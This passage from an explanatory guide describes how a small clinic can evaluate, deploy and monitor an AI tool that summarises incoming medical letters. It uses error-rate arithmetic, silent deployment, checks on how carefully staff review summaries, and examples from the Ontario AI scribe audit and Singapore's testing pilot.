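A system card can run to hundreds of pages, but the clinic needs only a few facts from it: which languages and kinds of document the developer tested, any uses the developer advises against, and any safeguards that exist only in the developer's own products. If the developer tested the model only on typed English text and a quarter of the clinic's letters are scans of handwriting, the results don't cover those scans. The clinic can test the tool on scans itself or keep them out of the tool.

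The card will leave other questions open:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the tool use, and how will we hear about a change? | Software firm |
| Does the tool split or shorten long letters before the model receives them? | Software firm |
| What appears on the screen if a filter blocks a letter? | Software firm |
| What serious errors have other clinics reported? | Software firm |
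| How often did the model leave out facts in tests on long documents? | Developer |
| Did those tests use the version that customers get? | Developer |
| When will the developer withdraw this version? | Developer |
| Have other companies' products shown the same fault? | Developer |

The clinic has no contract with the developer, so the firm has to pass on the questions that only the developer can answer. The clinic should also report any new fault to the firm first. The firm can then send the same letter straight to the model several times, without its own instructions or software. If the model reliably includes the allergy, the fault is probably in the firm's product. If the model still leaves the allergy out, the firm should report the fault to the developer.

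### What 300 letters can show

For the test, the clinic should take 300 letters in the order they arrived. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends consecutive cases because people leave out unclear ones when they choose examples. A doctor should list the important facts in each letter before seeing the summary, so that a fluent summary doesn't influence the list. The firm should keep the model version fixed throughout.

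The clinic should add a few difficult letters but count their results separately, because they would distort the error rate. Real mistakes can suggest what to include. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the coating of the nerves. An automated score might barely change after such an error. McKinney and colleagues warn that even scores designed to compare the meaning of two texts can miss negations and numbers. The clinic should run each difficult letter several times, since the tool may get it right once and wrong the next time.

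Suppose the tool makes no serious error in the 300 ordinary letters. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 200 letters a day, that is

200 × 0.01 = 2 serious errors a day

or 500 in a year of 250 working days. If one unnoticed error in 20 leads to an injury, up to 25 patients a year could come to harm with no check at all. Staff who caught four errors in five would bring that down to five. These are upper limits, and the true figures may be close to zero, but the clinic can't tell from 300 letters.

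It therefore shouldn't let the summaries replace the letters yet. For the first three weeks, its clinicians could read every letter as usual and then compare it with the summary. If each comparison takes an extra 30 seconds, 3,000 will take 25 hours, about as long as the careful test of 300 took. This resembles silent deployment, in which a tool runs on new cases but nobody relies on it. McKinney and colleagues place silent deployment between tests on old cases and a randomised trial.

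A quick look will miss some errors. If the clinicians catch four in five and log none in the three weeks, the highest plausible error rate is

3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.8) ≈ 0.125%

or one serious error every four days. With the same assumptions about checking and injuries, the upper limit falls from five injuries a year to fewer than one.

### Deciding how to use the tool

The clinic must then decide whether the tool would still save time if clinicians checked its summaries permanently. Suppose a clinician needs three minutes to read a letter in full, or ten hours for a day's 200 letters. Comparing every detail of each summary with its letter takes five minutes, or nearly 17 hours a day, so the clinic would do better without the tool. A shorter check might take two minutes, in which the clinician reads the summary and checks only the patient's name, diagnoses, allergies, medicines and requested actions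 against the letter. That comes to 6 hours 40 minutes a day, which is more than three hours less than reading every letter in full.

The short check is useful only if it catches most serious errors, which the clinic can measure with a small test. Someone puts errors into 20 practice summaries and mixes them with correct ones. If the clinicians find 16 of the 20, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. This range is wide, and people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, but finding only six of the 20 would be a clear warning.

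Given these figures, the clinic could reasonably adopt the tool for typed letters from the hospitals in its test. A clinician would do the short check on every summary, and a doctor would open the original letter before starting or changing a medicine. The clinic would not send summaries to patients as advice. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* is similarly cautious about AI-drafted messages to patients. It finds support only for closely supervised studies in which a clinician reviews every draft.

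### Keeping watch after the launch

The clinic can also use the daily check for monitoring. Suppose it has decided that one serious error in 1,000 summaries is tolerable, because its doctors miss at least as much when they skim the letters. The clinic handles 1,000 letters a week, so if staff catch four errors in five, they should log slightly fewer than one a week on average. At that rate, they would log three or more by chance in about one week in 20. If the true error rate were 1%, they would log three or more almost every week. A rule to stop and investigate when staff log three errors in a week is therefore crude but effective.

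A clinic may use the same model for several jobs without realising that the errors in them are connected. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor a model's abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that depend on them. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to write hospital summaries, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Each task produces only a few reports of missing information. By looking at the reports together, the hospital finds that errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

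Combining reports from several tasks makes a real increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose three tasks each normally produce two such reports a month, and this month each produces four. Four or more from a single task would happen by chance about one month in seven, but twelve or more across all three would happen by chance about one month in 50.

But the hospital in the example is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues give no results from a real one. Their full scheme includes dashboards, AI judges and staff to investigate causes, which a small clinic can't afford. The clinic could still keep one shared log for all its AI tools, with columns for the model, the type of error and the length of the input. It should also keep monitoring the letter tool separately, because a fault in one firm's software won't show up in other firms' tools.

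After an update, the clinic repeats the test on its 300 letters and the difficult ones. This takes less time than it did at first because the doctor has already listed the facts to look for. If the firm can't offer the new version in advance, clinicians should go back to reading letters in full until they have finished the test. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, which would make it easier to go back.

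### Sharing the work

Clinics could pool their tests if they used the same version of the tool and agreed on what counts as a serious error. Bielick and colleagues suggest networks of similar institutions for conditions too rare to test locally. They also want suppliers to provide ready-made tools for local testing. A shared test can still be poor, as Ontario, Canada, discovered with AI scribes.

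Ontario's procurement agency and its partners evaluated AI scribes on behalf of the province's doctors and approved 20 suppliers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found the evaluation inadequate. Nine of the 20 products had invented information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 had missed important details about mental health, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). The agency approved the suppliers even though 11 of them had provided no outside audit report or security certificate and five had left out required assessments of security threats and privacy. CP24 (2026) reports that the accuracy of the notes had relatively little weight in the scoring.

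*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* explains that the test used only two simulated conversations per product. A scribe that made a mistake in one conversation in ten would pass both 81% of the time. All 20 products still had some problem, which suggests that errors were common, at least on those two scripts. The shared test found the faults, which few doctors could have done for 20 products, but the agency failed in how it used the results.

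Singapore has tried a public test service. In a pilot that began in February 2025, 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the testers had to be independent of the organisations that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not only the model inside it. Fifteen of the 17 applications summarised text (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, so the clinic's doctors would still have to spend time on testing if it used such a service.

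The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. For the letter tool, the software firm would be a better applicant than the clinic, because all its customers could use the result. The firm would also have to ask for a test that checks for missing allergies. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a starter kit that initially covered hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data and deliberate attacks, and a missing allergy doesn't clearly belong to any of these.

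Sharing reports of errors takes fewer resources than sharing tests. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the patients' watchdog began its research after patients told local branches about errors in their records. Patients are a useful source, although the health worker who spoke to Nolan said many elderly or less literate patients might not notice a mistake. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) is an entry in a public register of AI incidents. Another clinic would learn more from a report that named the product and version, described the kind of letter and explained what went wrong. Kellogg and colleagues propose a national database of this kind, but institutions would first have to log their use of AI in the same way.

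A professional association could also write standard contract clauses for its members. For the letter tool, these might require the software firm to:

- name the model and version, and give 30 days' notice of any change;
- let the clinic run its own test letters on the new version first;
- tell every customer about serious errors that any customer reports;
- let the clinic leave without penalty if an update fails its test.

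Nobody seems to have measured whether clauses like these reduce errors. But if enough clinics insisted on them, a small clinic would at least get terms it could not have negotiated alone.

### When a completed checklist means little

A clinic could complete all seven steps and still have an unsafe tool. People may treat a completed form or an official list of approved products as proof of safety. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes say the audit's most significant finding was that the Ontario agency relied on unverified information from suppliers. They rank this above the errors in the notes. Derczynski and colleagues had a similar worry about automated tests, which produce a score even when the test data is out of date.

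The audit recommended that suppliers make users confirm that they have reviewed each note, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. A confirmation button creates a record, but a busy doctor can click it without reading the note. The London practice already required a person to review every document. Chiddingfold Surgery, an English practice that uses AI on hospital letters, promises its patients the same in *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), but the review helps only if staff do it carefully.

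The clinic can check how carefully staff review the summaries by counting their corrections. If staff have approved 1,000 summaries without changing one, either the summaries are excellent or staff aren't reading them. The clinic can find out which by giving them another batch with planted mistakes. Before the trial begins, while nobody is yet used to the tool, the clinic should also write down what would make it stop using it.

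The clinic should not deploy a tool that acts on a summary before a person has seen it, or whose maker changes the model without notice. It should also refuse the tool if an adequate check takes longer than reading the letter. If only some letters cause problems, the clinic can exclude those. Bielick and colleagues suggest limiting AI to common conditions with good evidence and leaving rare ones to human judgement.

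The clinic can also wait for better evidence. A London hospital trust has used an AI tool to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and the health service plans to offer it nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that two doctors' organisations want more proof that the tool is safe and properly regulated before more hospitals use it. A clinic considering a similar product could ask the supplier for the error logs from its first customers, and keep reading its letters in full until the logs arrive.
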